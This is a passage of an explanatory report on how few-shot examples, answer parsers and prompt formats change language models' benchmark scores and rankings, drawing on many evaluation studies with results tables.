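| SmolLM2 1.7B | Reworded | 36.9 | 40.3 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | One example | 39.7 | 43.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

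Adding one example helped much more before training than after it. It raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's score by 44.4 points before training but lowered it by 3.1 points afterwards. SmolLM2 gained 29.5 points before training and 2 after it. The training had mostly fixed the same problem as the example, so a comparison without examples made the training look four to eight times as effective as it did with one example. Rewording the prompt worked nearly as well as adding an example.

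In the one-example rows, Qwen2.5 1.5B improved by 16.8 points under the strict parser and 3.6 under the lenient one, so much of the strict gain still came from better formatting, which a single example had not fixed. Larger models started out better but showed the same pattern with the default prompt. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 77.7% to 91.6% under the strict parser and fell slightly under the lenient one.

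A lenient parser can give credit for a number that the model did not present as its answer, so Chang and colleagues had people check outputs in three settings. In all three, the gain measured by the strict parser was larger than the gain in correct answers.

Their training runs lasted only 100 steps. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that format changes come first and that longer training can bring gains beyond format. They also used Qwen2.5 1.5B, and trained it for another 2,000 steps after the short run had apparently levelled off. Its accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The strict score also reached 40.8%, so by then the model was losing almost nothing to its format.

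### How much of the gain is format?

Papers often report that training on mathematics also improves a model's scores in other subjects. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, checked this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC, using four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The average gain was 22.5 points with parsers copied from public testing code, but only 4.0 points on the same outputs with a parser that accepted a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. By this measure, 82% of the gain was due to format. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead.

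The base models had mostly stated their answers in ordinary sentences. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Whether training seemed to help could depend on the parser. On one set of 500 questions, scores rose 30.6 points after training under two parsers that read only the box, rose 1.0 point under one that also took letters from the text, and fell 1.8 points under one that looked for a line starting "Answer:".

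The 82% isn't an estimate for any published result, because Lyu wrote the prompts and used some of the parsers on benchmarks whose publishers don't use them. For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with a different method, only about 2% of the gain came from formatting (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The 32-billion-parameter base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. With only one such pair, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the model's size or its training.

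*Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) reports an intermediate figure. It takes questions that a base model failed at first but solved in at least one of many attempts, and counts how many a further-trained model then answered correctly. On 125 such questions from GSM8K, the further-trained model answered 46.4% correctly when each model had its own prompt format and 19.2% when both had the same one. About 41% of the newly correct answers remained with the shared format, and 50% did on a second set of mathematics problems. The samples are small, and the 19.2% represents only 24 questions.

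Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove differences in task familiarity by giving every model a short round of reinforcement learning on the benchmark before testing it. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost vanished after the extra training. That training could have improved the base model's reasoning as well as its format, so the change can't be attributed to format alone. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept their advantage.

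These experiments support part of the essay's argument. Poorly measured starting scores did inflate gains, sometimes enormously, but real improvements remained in several careful tests. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the most surprising claims, such as learning from inaccurate rewards, hold only where the model is already good at the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning still worked on tasks where the model was weaker.

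Testing every model the same way doesn't guarantee a sound baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B at 3.3% on MATH-500 and the instruction-tuned version at 57.5%. In Lyu's tests, almost all of that base model's outputs ran until they hit the token limit, so some of the 54-point difference may come from the base model failing to stop and give an answer.

### Size, age and training

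Larger and newer models usually have smaller shortfalls, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of size or age. Newer models have usually had more training on instructions and worked solutions, and larger models often come from different training runs. The size trend also has exceptions. In Westerhoff and colleagues' test with a 50-token limit, Qwen3-32B had a shortfall of 34 points, while the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B had none.

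Familiarity with a particular answer format seems to affect scores a lot. *R³L* (2026) compares models' zero-shot scores under two required formats, with answers either in a box or between tags. On GSM8K, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower with the tags. Llama 3.2 3B scored about the same with both, and Qwen3-4B did better with the tags on several benchmarks. The paper attributes the Qwen2.5 result to heavy training on boxed answers.

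More training can create a formatting problem. Chang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B to put its answer after four hash signs, and it did so in 95% of its outputs. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with boxed answers, in five separate runs, and repeated the request. In four runs, the share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points because the model kept using the box. In the fifth, it rose by 2.5 points. A model that has become better at mathematics can therefore score lower on a mathematics benchmark that uses another format.

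For frontier models, the few available measurements show small effects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, on predicting which of two research ideas would work better. These are its accuracies in percent:

| Reasoning effort | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65 | 57.89 |
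| Medium | 59.61 | 59.03 |
| High | 61.10 | 60.41 |

No difference exceeds 0.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had little to gain from examples in the audio tests, and Gemini Flash Lite, a smaller commercial model, already scored 0.89 out of 1 without them on the news-sorting task in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026). But choosing between two ideas requires almost no formatting, so the GPT-5 result may not apply to benchmarks with a demanding format. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 14 points in the 2026 linguistics contest when the organisers repaired the format of its answers. It is unknown whether solved examples would have recovered those points.

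## Why is giving every model the same examples argued to be fairer?

Testing models without examples (zero-shot) lowers their scores by widely different amounts, so it can change their ranking. Many benchmarks therefore put the same solved examples in every model's prompt, and some of their designers call this fairer.

### The argument in steps

Put together from several papers, the argument runs like this:

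1. The tester wants to compare how good models are at a task, such as school mathematics.
2. A zero-shot score also depends on how well a model guesses the tester's conventions, such as which labels count and where the final answer goes.
3. Some models guess better than others for reasons unrelated to the task. One may have trained on many similar tests, for example.
4. Putting the same examples in every prompt gives all the models the same information about the conventions.

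The differences that remain between the scores should then have more to do with the task.

The purpose of a comparison determines whether it should measure only ability at the task, and no experiment can settle that question. Researchers choosing a base model to train further mostly want to know what it has already learned, because later training can teach it how to answer. Gu and colleagues wrote the OLMES standard partly with that choice in mind. Someone choosing a chatbot may care just as much about whether it follows the instructions in the prompt.

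The other three steps are empirical. There is strong evidence that guessing the conventions affects zero-shot scores. For example, Qwen3-32B's mathematics score rose by 34 points after Westerhoff and colleagues added a boxed "1+1". In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a large benchmark, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) varied the number of examples from none to 16. On every task except summarising news, the first example clearly improved the score of every model they tried this on, sometimes from 0%. More examples brought no consistent benefit. One example can hardly teach a model to judge film reviews, so most of the first gain probably came from showing the conventions. But these models were from 2022 or earlier, and few had any training in following instructions.

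Models also differ in how familiar they are with tests. Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025), in *La Leaderboard*, a ranking of models on tasks in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, point out that multiple-choice datasets are rare in smaller languages. A model trained mostly on English has probably seen the format more often in English, so it could lose points in Basque because the format is unfamiliar, not because its Basque is weak. But familiarity with tests is not always unrelated to the task, since training on thousands of exam questions teaches a model the subject as well as the format. Shared examples can make up for unfamiliarity with the format, but a model that learned more of the subject will still score higher, as it should.

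The last step is true almost by definition, since the same text contains the same information. But the conclusion needs something more, which is that the models make about equally good use of that information. The product formula shows why. If c is the chance that a model gets the conventions right, and a the chance that its answer is correct when it does, then for two models

$$\frac{\text{score}_1}{\text{score}_2} = \frac{c_1}{c_2} \times \frac{a_1}{a_2}$$

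The scores reflect the models' abilities if c is the same for both, even if both lose some points. If c differs, the ratio of the two values distorts the comparison.

In the audio tests by Piao and colleagues, one example raised this ratio from 0.61 to 0.99 for Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, which would have made a strict comparison between them almost fair. For Qwen2-Audio and Gemini, the ratio rose only from 0.41 to 0.56. Qwen2-Audio had the same help as the others but would still have lost nearly half its points because of the format. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, an example even lowered the score of Llama 3.3 70B while raising that of Llama 3.1 8B.

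The case for giving every model the same examples has to rest on the information they give about the conventions. The need to test all models in the same way is a separate argument, and a fixed instruction with no examples would also meet that need. There are good reasons for a common standard, since published scores often come from different setups. Gu and colleagues found three scores for Mistral-7B on the harder ARC questions, from 54.9% to 60.0%, and measured 78.6% themselves with letters. When Liang and colleagues began their work, a typical model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's main tasks, and the original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no dataset in common. HELM raised that share of tasks to 96.0%.

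### Which examples should all the models get?

Brown and colleagues called some zero-shot tests "unfairly hard" and gave the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash. It isn't clear what format the table should have or what it should include, and they add that even a careful explanation may not make this clear. A sample table for another race would show most of what is wanted.

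Liang and colleagues use five examples per task and give every model the same five for every question. In classification tasks, the examples cover the five most common classes. Keeping the examples fixed is more realistic, because someone who has only five labelled examples has to use those five every time. It also makes scores depend more on which examples are chosen, so they run each test three times with different sets.

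For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst set of examples was below three points. On one task, answering questions from a passage, the typical gap was about 17 points. GPT-3's scores on that task, measured by overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636. A tester who used only the first set would have badly underestimated GPT-3. *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), which uses HELM's software with a single set of examples, warns that a poor set would affect every model's performance. Using the same poor set for every model is fair only if it lowers all their scores by the same amount.

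Liang and colleagues admit that their rule doesn't suit every model. They gave T0++ five examples, although its developers designed it to work without any. T5's developers didn't design it to learn from examples in a prompt or to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues recommend that developers state how others should test their models.

OLMES reduces the role of luck by using hand-picked, balanced examples. But with five examples and four options, one letter has to be the correct answer twice. Grandury and colleagues avoid this by matching the number of examples to the number of options. A task with four options gets four examples, and each option is correct once, in random order.

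Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, instead draw their examples at random. Their early experiments suggested that examples chosen in other ways can work well for one model but not for another. They also advise against adjusting prompts to individual models. Picking examples by hand for clarity and balance isn't necessarily unfair, but choosing them based on one model's scores would give that model an advantage.

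*La Leaderboard* ranks base and instruction-tuned models together, so the number of examples is also a question of fairness. Grandury and colleagues wanted enough examples to be fair to base models "without helping instruct models too much". They chose three for tasks with complicated prompts (such as recognising paraphrases), two for simple question answering, and none where the prompt already makes the task clear. Every model gets the same number on a given task.

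The worry that examples help instruction-tuned models too much is hard to reconcile with the argument for giving every model the same examples. If examples only explained the conventions, they couldn't help a model that already knew them. The worry makes sense only if examples can also raise scores in other ways. Grandury and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either base or instruction-tuned models. For instance, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B beat the base version by 4.5 points in Spanish but trailed it by 2.3 in Catalan. These results are compatible with a fair test, but they don't show that the examples made it fair, because there was no zero-shot run of the same tasks for comparison.

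*CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) uses examples for another reason, to keep a model's score from depending on the tester's skill at writing prompts. Its 190 questions ask models to analyse simulated measurements of materials. Nearly all the prompts contain three datasets with correct answers, followed by a fourth for the model to solve.

In early trials, some models just repeated an answer from the examples. Wong and colleagues therefore made sure that the correct answer never matched one of those. Their scoring formula gives partial credit for near misses:

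$$\text{score} = \frac{\gamma^2}{(x - x_0)^2 + \gamma^2}$$

x is the model's answer, x₀ is the correct answer, and γ is the tolerance, which is 0.003 electronvolts for energies. An answer that is off by 0.003 electronvolts scores 0.5, and one that is off by 0.5 electronvolts scores about 0.00004. Copying an example's answer therefore scores close to zero unless that answer happens to be very close to the correct one.

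These examples teach more than conventions. The prompts deliberately don't explain how to analyse the data, so the model has to work out a method from the solved cases. The benchmark therefore partly measures learning from examples, and a zero-shot version would be a different test. It is also unclear how much the examples reduced the tester's influence. The datasets are so long that Wong and colleagues couldn't vary the number of examples without also changing the level of detail or the length of the prompt. The setup still mattered, because Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored much higher when they could write and run code, while Qwen3's score hardly changed.

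### Comparing models with people

Comparisons between models and people are a separate case, because most studies in cognitive science let participants practise first. Webson and colleagues call the lack of any warm-up in their own experiment contrived for this reason. They conclude that few-shot testing is probably a better way to find out what a model can do, although the tester then has to account for the effects of the examples.

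Webson and colleagues also report Andrew Lampinen's argument that a zero-shot test may be a poor way to study what a model can do. Models learn to continue text, and a question could plausibly be followed by a blank line for someone to fill in or a joke about the question. This argument is strong for base models but weaker for the instruction-tuned models that Webson and colleagues tested, whose training had prepared them to answer questions directly. The researchers think zero-shot failures still count as evidence, because many studies have found models insensitive to instructions, across different tasks, model sizes and kinds of training.

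A small pilot study by Webson and colleagues suggests that examples can change what people do too. Students answered 32 yes-or-no items, and eight of the students learned after each item whether their answer was right. Some students were asked whether one sentence paraphrased another, but the feedback was based on whether the second sentence followed from the first. Those who got feedback soon switched to this hidden task, while the others kept judging paraphrases. Of the students asked about grammar, one worked out the hidden task from the feedback and another only became confused.

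With so few students, this is little more than an anecdote, and feedback after an answer is not quite the same as a solved example before it. But it suggests that examples can replace an instruction as well as clarify it, so a high few-shot score doesn't show that the instruction was clear to the person or model.

Brown and colleagues thought one example, or sometimes none, gave the fairest comparison with people. Researchers who hire people online to write test questions often show them one example first, so a prompt with one example gives a model roughly the same guidance. A person asked to translate a sentence into French would need only the instruction.

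Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) used zero-shot prompts for similar reasons in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. Their questions tested whether models understand non-literal language. In one, a woman points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband, who is about to leave, "Are you going out?" The models got nearly the same instructions as people had in an earlier experiment, but with a line listing the answer numbers instead of the request to answer quickly. Hu and colleagues also wanted to measure what the models had learned in training, without any adaptation to examples in the prompt.

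They used log-likelihood scoring on the answer numbers, which removes much of the usual reason for adding examples.

When a model is compared with people, it should see the same number of examples as the human participants did, even if that number is zero. The two sides still aren't equal, because adults have years of experience answering quizzes and filling in forms.

### But users rarely supply examples

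People rarely give a chatbot five solved examples before asking it a question, so a zero-shot score may be more relevant to them, and a model that needs examples before it follows a clear instruction has a real fault. Ai2 (2026), a research institute, makes this point about its instruction-following benchmark IFBench. A user might want a three-sentence summary, or an answer that includes one word and avoids another, and a model can understand the topic but fail to follow the instruction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a widely used leaderboard's documentation, likewise explains that testing without examples suits modern chat models and shows whether they can follow directions.

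This is the best objection to shared examples, but its strength depends on how clear the instruction is. In the news test by Long and colleagues, the answer "Politics" would have been the model's mistake only if the prompt had listed the accepted labels, which it hadn't. Artificial Analysis combines its zero-shot prompts with clear instructions and tolerant answer extraction, so that models don't lose points for answers that follow the prompt. Without those precautions, a zero-shot test would penalise models for what the tester left out.

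A zero-shot test with a strict parser isn't much like ordinary use. Someone who asks when a train arrives can use the answer "It arrives at 16:15" whether or not it includes the words "Final answer". Software that processes a model's output does need an exact format, but its developer can write a few examples once and include them in every request. The strict zero-shot score is therefore most relevant to a developer who needs an exact format but provides only an instruction.

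Combining the two qualities in one score also hides useful information from users. Suppose one model gets 80% of the questions right and presents 90% of its correct answers in the required format, while another gets 90% right and presents 80% of its correct answers in that format. Both score 72%. A person who reads the answers would be better off with the second model, but can't tell this from the scores. Measuring instruction-following separately avoids the problem. Ai2 wrote in May 2026 that Artificial Analysis had added IFBench, an instruction-following test, to its main index the year before. The current version of the index, 5.0.1, no longer includes IFBench, which is now reported separately.

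The objection is weak for base models, because hardly anyone uses them as chatbots. Liang and colleagues chose simple, generic prompts for HELM because they think of prompts as something users write, and they wanted to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain requests. Yet HELM's prompts normally contain five solved examples, which few users would write.

### What leaderboards and model reports do in 2026

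The use of examples now depends largely on whether the model is a base model or a finished product. Artificial Analysis tests finished models without examples, and its index now consists mostly of long practical tasks. In AA-Briefcase, one of the most heavily weighted tests in the index, a model works through the files of a simulated business project and can take up to 500 turns on each task. A solved example for this test would have to include a large part of another project.

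A zero-shot test of this kind explains its conventions in the instructions instead of through examples, so the model doesn't have to guess what the tester wants. The instructions specify which folder to save files in, what to name them, and that only work submitted through a particular tool will count. Few chatbot users write instructions this detailed.

Artificial Analysis describes its conditions as identical for all models, but some settings differ. Models without reasoning can write up to 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models get the highest limit their developers allow. The setting that controls randomness also differs between the two groups, and a developer can recommend another value. These exceptions are sensible because identical settings aren't always fair. A low token limit, for example, would cut off reasoning models before they answered.

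Developers' own reports can be further from a common standard. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash says that its scores normally count one attempt per question, without voting among several answers, and that results on smaller benchmarks are averaged over several trials. Most of the scores for competing models come from those models' developers. A table of such scores can therefore compare models that answered the same questions under different prompts and settings.

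Reports on base models still rely heavily on examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares three base models on 24 benchmarks under the same settings. Twenty of the benchmarks use examples, ranging from one example for a reading test to 25 for two tests of factual knowledge. The report also describes three reasoning modes for the finished models, which differ in how much the model writes before it answers. Readers need to know which mode was used to interpret a finished model's score.

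The number of examples used for each test has become a matter of custom. *ShopX* (2026), about a model for online shopping, *MobileMoE* (2026), about small models for phones, and *DeepSeek-V4* all use eight examples for GSM8K. *ShopX* and *DeepSeek-V4* also both use five for MMLU-Pro, while *MobileMoE* and *DeepSeek-V4* both use five for MMLU and none for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. *MobileMoE* uses the same numbers for instruction-tuned models, so some finished models are still tested with examples.

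However, models given the same number of examples may not have been given the same ones. DeepSeek used its own internal testing software, while the other two used a public program, so their "8-shot" prompts may have differed.

Some base models are now tested without examples too, but these tests can go wrong. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares base models this way on difficult mathematics and programming problems. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 96.7% of the problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, in at least one of 32 attempts. But the table leaves out DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base because its scores stayed close to zero in every setting the developers tried.

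That model isn't weak by other measures. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model scores 90.8% on GSM8K with eight examples and 57.4% on MATH with four. The contest problems are much harder, so a lack of ability could explain some of the failures in mathematics. It is a poor explanation for the near-zero scores in programming, because the model solves 69.5% of HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, with no examples. A problem with the prompt or with how the model ends its answers seems more likely, although the published scores can't confirm this. Leaving the model out was better than publishing a misleading zero, but it leaves readers with no comparison.

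A few reports give results for more than one setting. *Think Twice* (2026), which compares base models using identical prompts and scoring rules, reports MMLU scores with its default prompt, with five examples and in the cloze format. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about the characters in a text, reports scores with zero, one and four examples, along with the share of outputs that its parser couldn't read. If a model's score rises with examples while its unreadable outputs disappear, answer format was at least part of the problem.

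## When do the same examples help some models and harm others?

Giving every model the same examples makes a comparison fair only if the models make about equally good use of them. Often they don't, and the difference can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

### Two models that changed places

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, a July 2026 study, tested five models on sorting the same 200 news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The prompt contained the four labels, an instruction to answer with only the label, and zero to eight examples.

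The scores are F1 scores averaged over the four labels, and a perfect score is 1. For each label, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of articles in that category to which the model gave that label.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
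| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

With no examples, Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B had the worst, 38 points lower. With one example, the smaller model scored 11 points higher than the larger one. Changes this large can't be due to chance in which articles were chosen. The 95% interval for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.864 to 0.945 without examples and 0.574 to 0.694 with two. But the gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be noise.

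The Llama 3.3 70B row comes from a second parser. The first one had failed to find a label in many of the model's outputs:

| Examples | Unreadable, first parser | Unreadable, second parser | F1, first parser | F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 2.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 2.0% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

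With five examples, the parser accounted for 53 points, far more than the 12 points the model really lost compared with its zero-shot score.

The paper's own example and code cast doubt on this account. Its example of a typical unreadable output is a sentence of about twenty words that ends in "**World**", but the test cut off every output after 20 tokens, so the sentence should have stopped before the label. The first parser, as printed, would also have found "World" there, because it searches for each label anywhere in the output and ignores case. The printed second parser can find a label that the first one missed only when the label is science and technology. Only 51 of the 200 articles belong to that category, so switching parsers could not have cut failures from 76% to 2%. Either the researchers ran different code from what they printed, or the figures are wrong.

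It is also unclear which parser scored Llama 3.1 8B, because only the 70B row is marked as corrected. Its score of 0.525 may include parse failures that a better parser would have avoided. The reversal doesn't depend on this, because Llama 3.1 8B would need a zero-shot score above 0.907 to undo it, and Llama 3.3 70B falls behind with one example under either parser.

The paper's explanations are guesses. It suggests that examples led Llama 3.3 70B to reason at length, which is hard to do in 20 tokens. It attributes the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B at eight examples to the length of the prompt, but eight short news articles take up a tiny part of the 128,000 tokens the model accepts. It also reports that Llama 4 Scout does better with even numbers of examples, although the model did as badly with eight as with one.

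Another possible explanation is that the study used one fixed selection of examples, sorted by label. One, two or three examples can't show all four labels, so some prompts left out sports or business. The confidence intervals account for the choice of articles but not the choice of examples, and another selection might have produced quite different curves.

### How an example can do harm

An example shows the model how long an answer should be, whether the tester meant it to or not. Take this invented prompt:

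```
Solve the problem step by step.

Problem: A box holds 12 eggs. How many eggs are in 7 boxes?
Answer: 84

Problem: A tank loses a fifth of its water each day. What share
is left after three days?
Answer:
```

The instruction is to show working, but the example contains none. A model that follows the instruction will calculate 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, while one that imitates the example has to give the answer without writing out any steps.

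This problem probably affected *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in 12 Southeast Asian languages. The researchers compared prompts with no examples to prompts with three examples that gave only the final answer. Scores in mathematics and science were notably lower with examples. The researchers suspect that the examples kept models from writing out their reasoning, but they didn't try examples that showed the reasoning, and they published the comparison as a chart without exact numbers. Their explanation is plausible, since Qwen3-32B also did much worse on hard problems when Westerhoff and colleagues changed its layers in a way that made it answer straight away.

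On the same benchmark, three examples helped most models with summaries and questions about a passage, where the tester wants short answers. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.8 on the English passage questions, compared with 87.9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Han and colleagues attribute Luna's low scores on this task to paraphrasing. The instructions had asked for the exact words of the passage, and an example would also have shown this.

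Examples can also mislead a model if they come from a slightly different task. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked models whether, for instance, a fake crowd is still a crowd. A short story before each question settled the matter: a fake crowd of paid actors is arguably a crowd, but one of painted dummies is not. The models chose among five answers from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes", and the researchers read off the most probable one, so no parser was involved. Five examples showed how to use the scale, one for each answer. They asked whether one thing counts as another, but unlike the test questions, they didn't repeat the noun. These are the shares of correct answers for three pairs of models:

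| Model | Five examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Both base versions of Llama 3 scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions with examples and lower without them. Across the study, four of five base models did better with the examples, and five of seven instruction-tuned models did better without them. (The paper's text gives the second count as three, but its tables show five.) The test had 56 questions, so a difference of seven points is only four answers. Most of the individual changes could be luck, so the split between base and instruction-tuned models is more convincing than any one model's result.

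Llama 2 70B is a special case. One of the five examples had the answer "Unsure", which led the base model to give that answer to many of the questions. The scoring rule always counted "Unsure" as wrong. The same outputs scored 0.82 under a looser rule that accepted any answer close to the average human rating.

Sometimes the examples contradict the instruction. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a program to find the instructions with the best zero-shot scores on 24 small tasks. One task was to find a rhyme for a word. Most of the instructions it picked told the model to repeat the word, which scored almost perfectly because every word rhymes with itself. When the researchers added examples with real rhymes, accuracy dropped sharply. Examples also hurt performance on two other tasks, naming the larger of two animals and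 giving the second letter of a word. An instruction tuned for zero-shot use may therefore need changing before examples are added.

### The same examples, opposite reactions

Adding examples doesn't change the ranking of models if it shifts every score by the same amount. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, found that it can raise some models' scores and lower others'. They asked 11 models questions about British government services. Their score rewards claims that agree with the official answer and penalises missing facts. They report that average scores fell and varied more when they added three examples, but scores fell for only six models and rose for the other five. The average over all 11 fell only from 0.813 to 0.810. Scores varied more from question to question for seven of the models.

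The ranking changed much more than the average score. With examples, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.842 to 0.797 and from third place to eighth, while Kimi K2 rose from 0.745 to 0.799 and from last place to seventh. The examples seem to have changed how much the models wrote. Llama 3.1 8B made 8.4 more claims per answer than the official text without examples, but only 5.0 more with them. Kimi K2 increased from 5.7 extra claims to 7.5. Of the six models that wrote less with examples, five scored lower.

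Llama 3.1 8B also judged which claims were correct, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favored its own answers. They tested the four OpenAI models they label as ChatGPT on only 500 questions, too few for a one-point change to mean much. But the 4.5-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B comes from 7,355 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Examples can also change how readily a model gives a certain answer without making it better at the task. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on finding money laundering in simulated bank transfers. One version of the prompt had 12 examples, eight illicit and four harmless, and the other had none. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent. The pattern score measures how well a model named the type of laundering.

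| Model | Illicit transfers flagged, no examples | Illicit transfers flagged, 12 examples | Pattern score, no examples | Pattern score, 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 79.2 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 99.9 | 95.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.8 | 84.9 | 6.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100.0 | 98.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 |

The near-perfect figures in the first column mean little because these models flagged almost every transfer, including the harmless ones. About a third of the flagged transfers were illicit, the same share as in the whole sample, and that share hardly changed with examples. GPT-OSS-20B simply flagged fewer transfers overall when given examples. Measured only by the share of illicit transfers found, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-397B were level without examples and 19 points apart with them, although neither could distinguish illicit transfers from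 harmless ones.

### Do examples hurt reasoning models?

People have advised against giving reasoning models examples since the first open ones came out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the model on thousands of samples of readable thinking and then by reinforcement learning. In the month the model was released, *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) told users to avoid few-shot prompts because they made it worse at complex tasks. Examples of someone else's method may help little once a model has learned its own way of working through a problem.

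*From Harm to Help* (2025) tested this with examples that should have been close to ideal. They were long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers chose for their relevance to each problem. Three Qwen3 models and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs attempted the problems with and without these examples. The examples lowered scores, and the larger DeepSeek model, with 32 billion parameters, did worse as it received more of them. Both DeepSeek models had learned from this style of reasoning, so unfamiliarity with it can't be the reason.

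By contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that one example was best or nearly best for most sizes of R1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, while two or three often did harm. For the 32-billion-parameter version, one example raised accuracy by 467% compared with a plain prompt. That is possible only if the plain prompt scored below 18%, which is suspiciously low for a model trained to solve such problems. Part of the gain may therefore be due to a bad baseline.

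The full DeepSeek-R1 also gained a lot from examples on a task that needs no difficult reasoning. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it rated product reviews on a five-level scale, and its accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. The line between a good review and a very good one is partly a convention, and examples can show that convention better than an instruction can. A worked solution to a different contest problem doesn't provide similar information.

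Examples harm reasoning models mostly when the problems are hard and the worked examples are long, and help mostly when the labels are a matter of convention, so "reasoning models don't need examples" is too broad a rule. These studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may react less. For instance, three examples changed GPT-5's accuracy in predicting research results by less than a point.

### Which examples, and in what order

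The choice of examples has been a known source of trouble since GPT-3. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) showed that the model favoured the most common label among its examples and the label of the last example. If three of four example reviews are positive, or if the last one is, the model calls too many reviews positive. A year later, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* showed that reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30%, according to *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*.

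The same prompt can affect models differently if some have these habits more strongly than others. Suppose the last example is a business story. A model that strongly favours the last label will mistake some world news for business, while a model without that habit won't lose accuracy this way. The July 2026 study kept its examples in a fixed order to control for such effects. This makes the effect the same on every run, but it doesn't remove it or make it the same for every model. Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, and eight in 40,320, so any one order is a very small sample.

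Balanced labels reduce the first problem, and random order spreads out the second. Evaluators still have to choose which examples to use, and GPT-3's scores differed widely across HELM's three example sets. A popular solution is to pick the examples most similar to each question, which improved ChatGPT's answers in Long and colleagues' tests. But in settings where examples already did worse than none, *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that replacing random examples with ones retrieved from training problems cut accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%.

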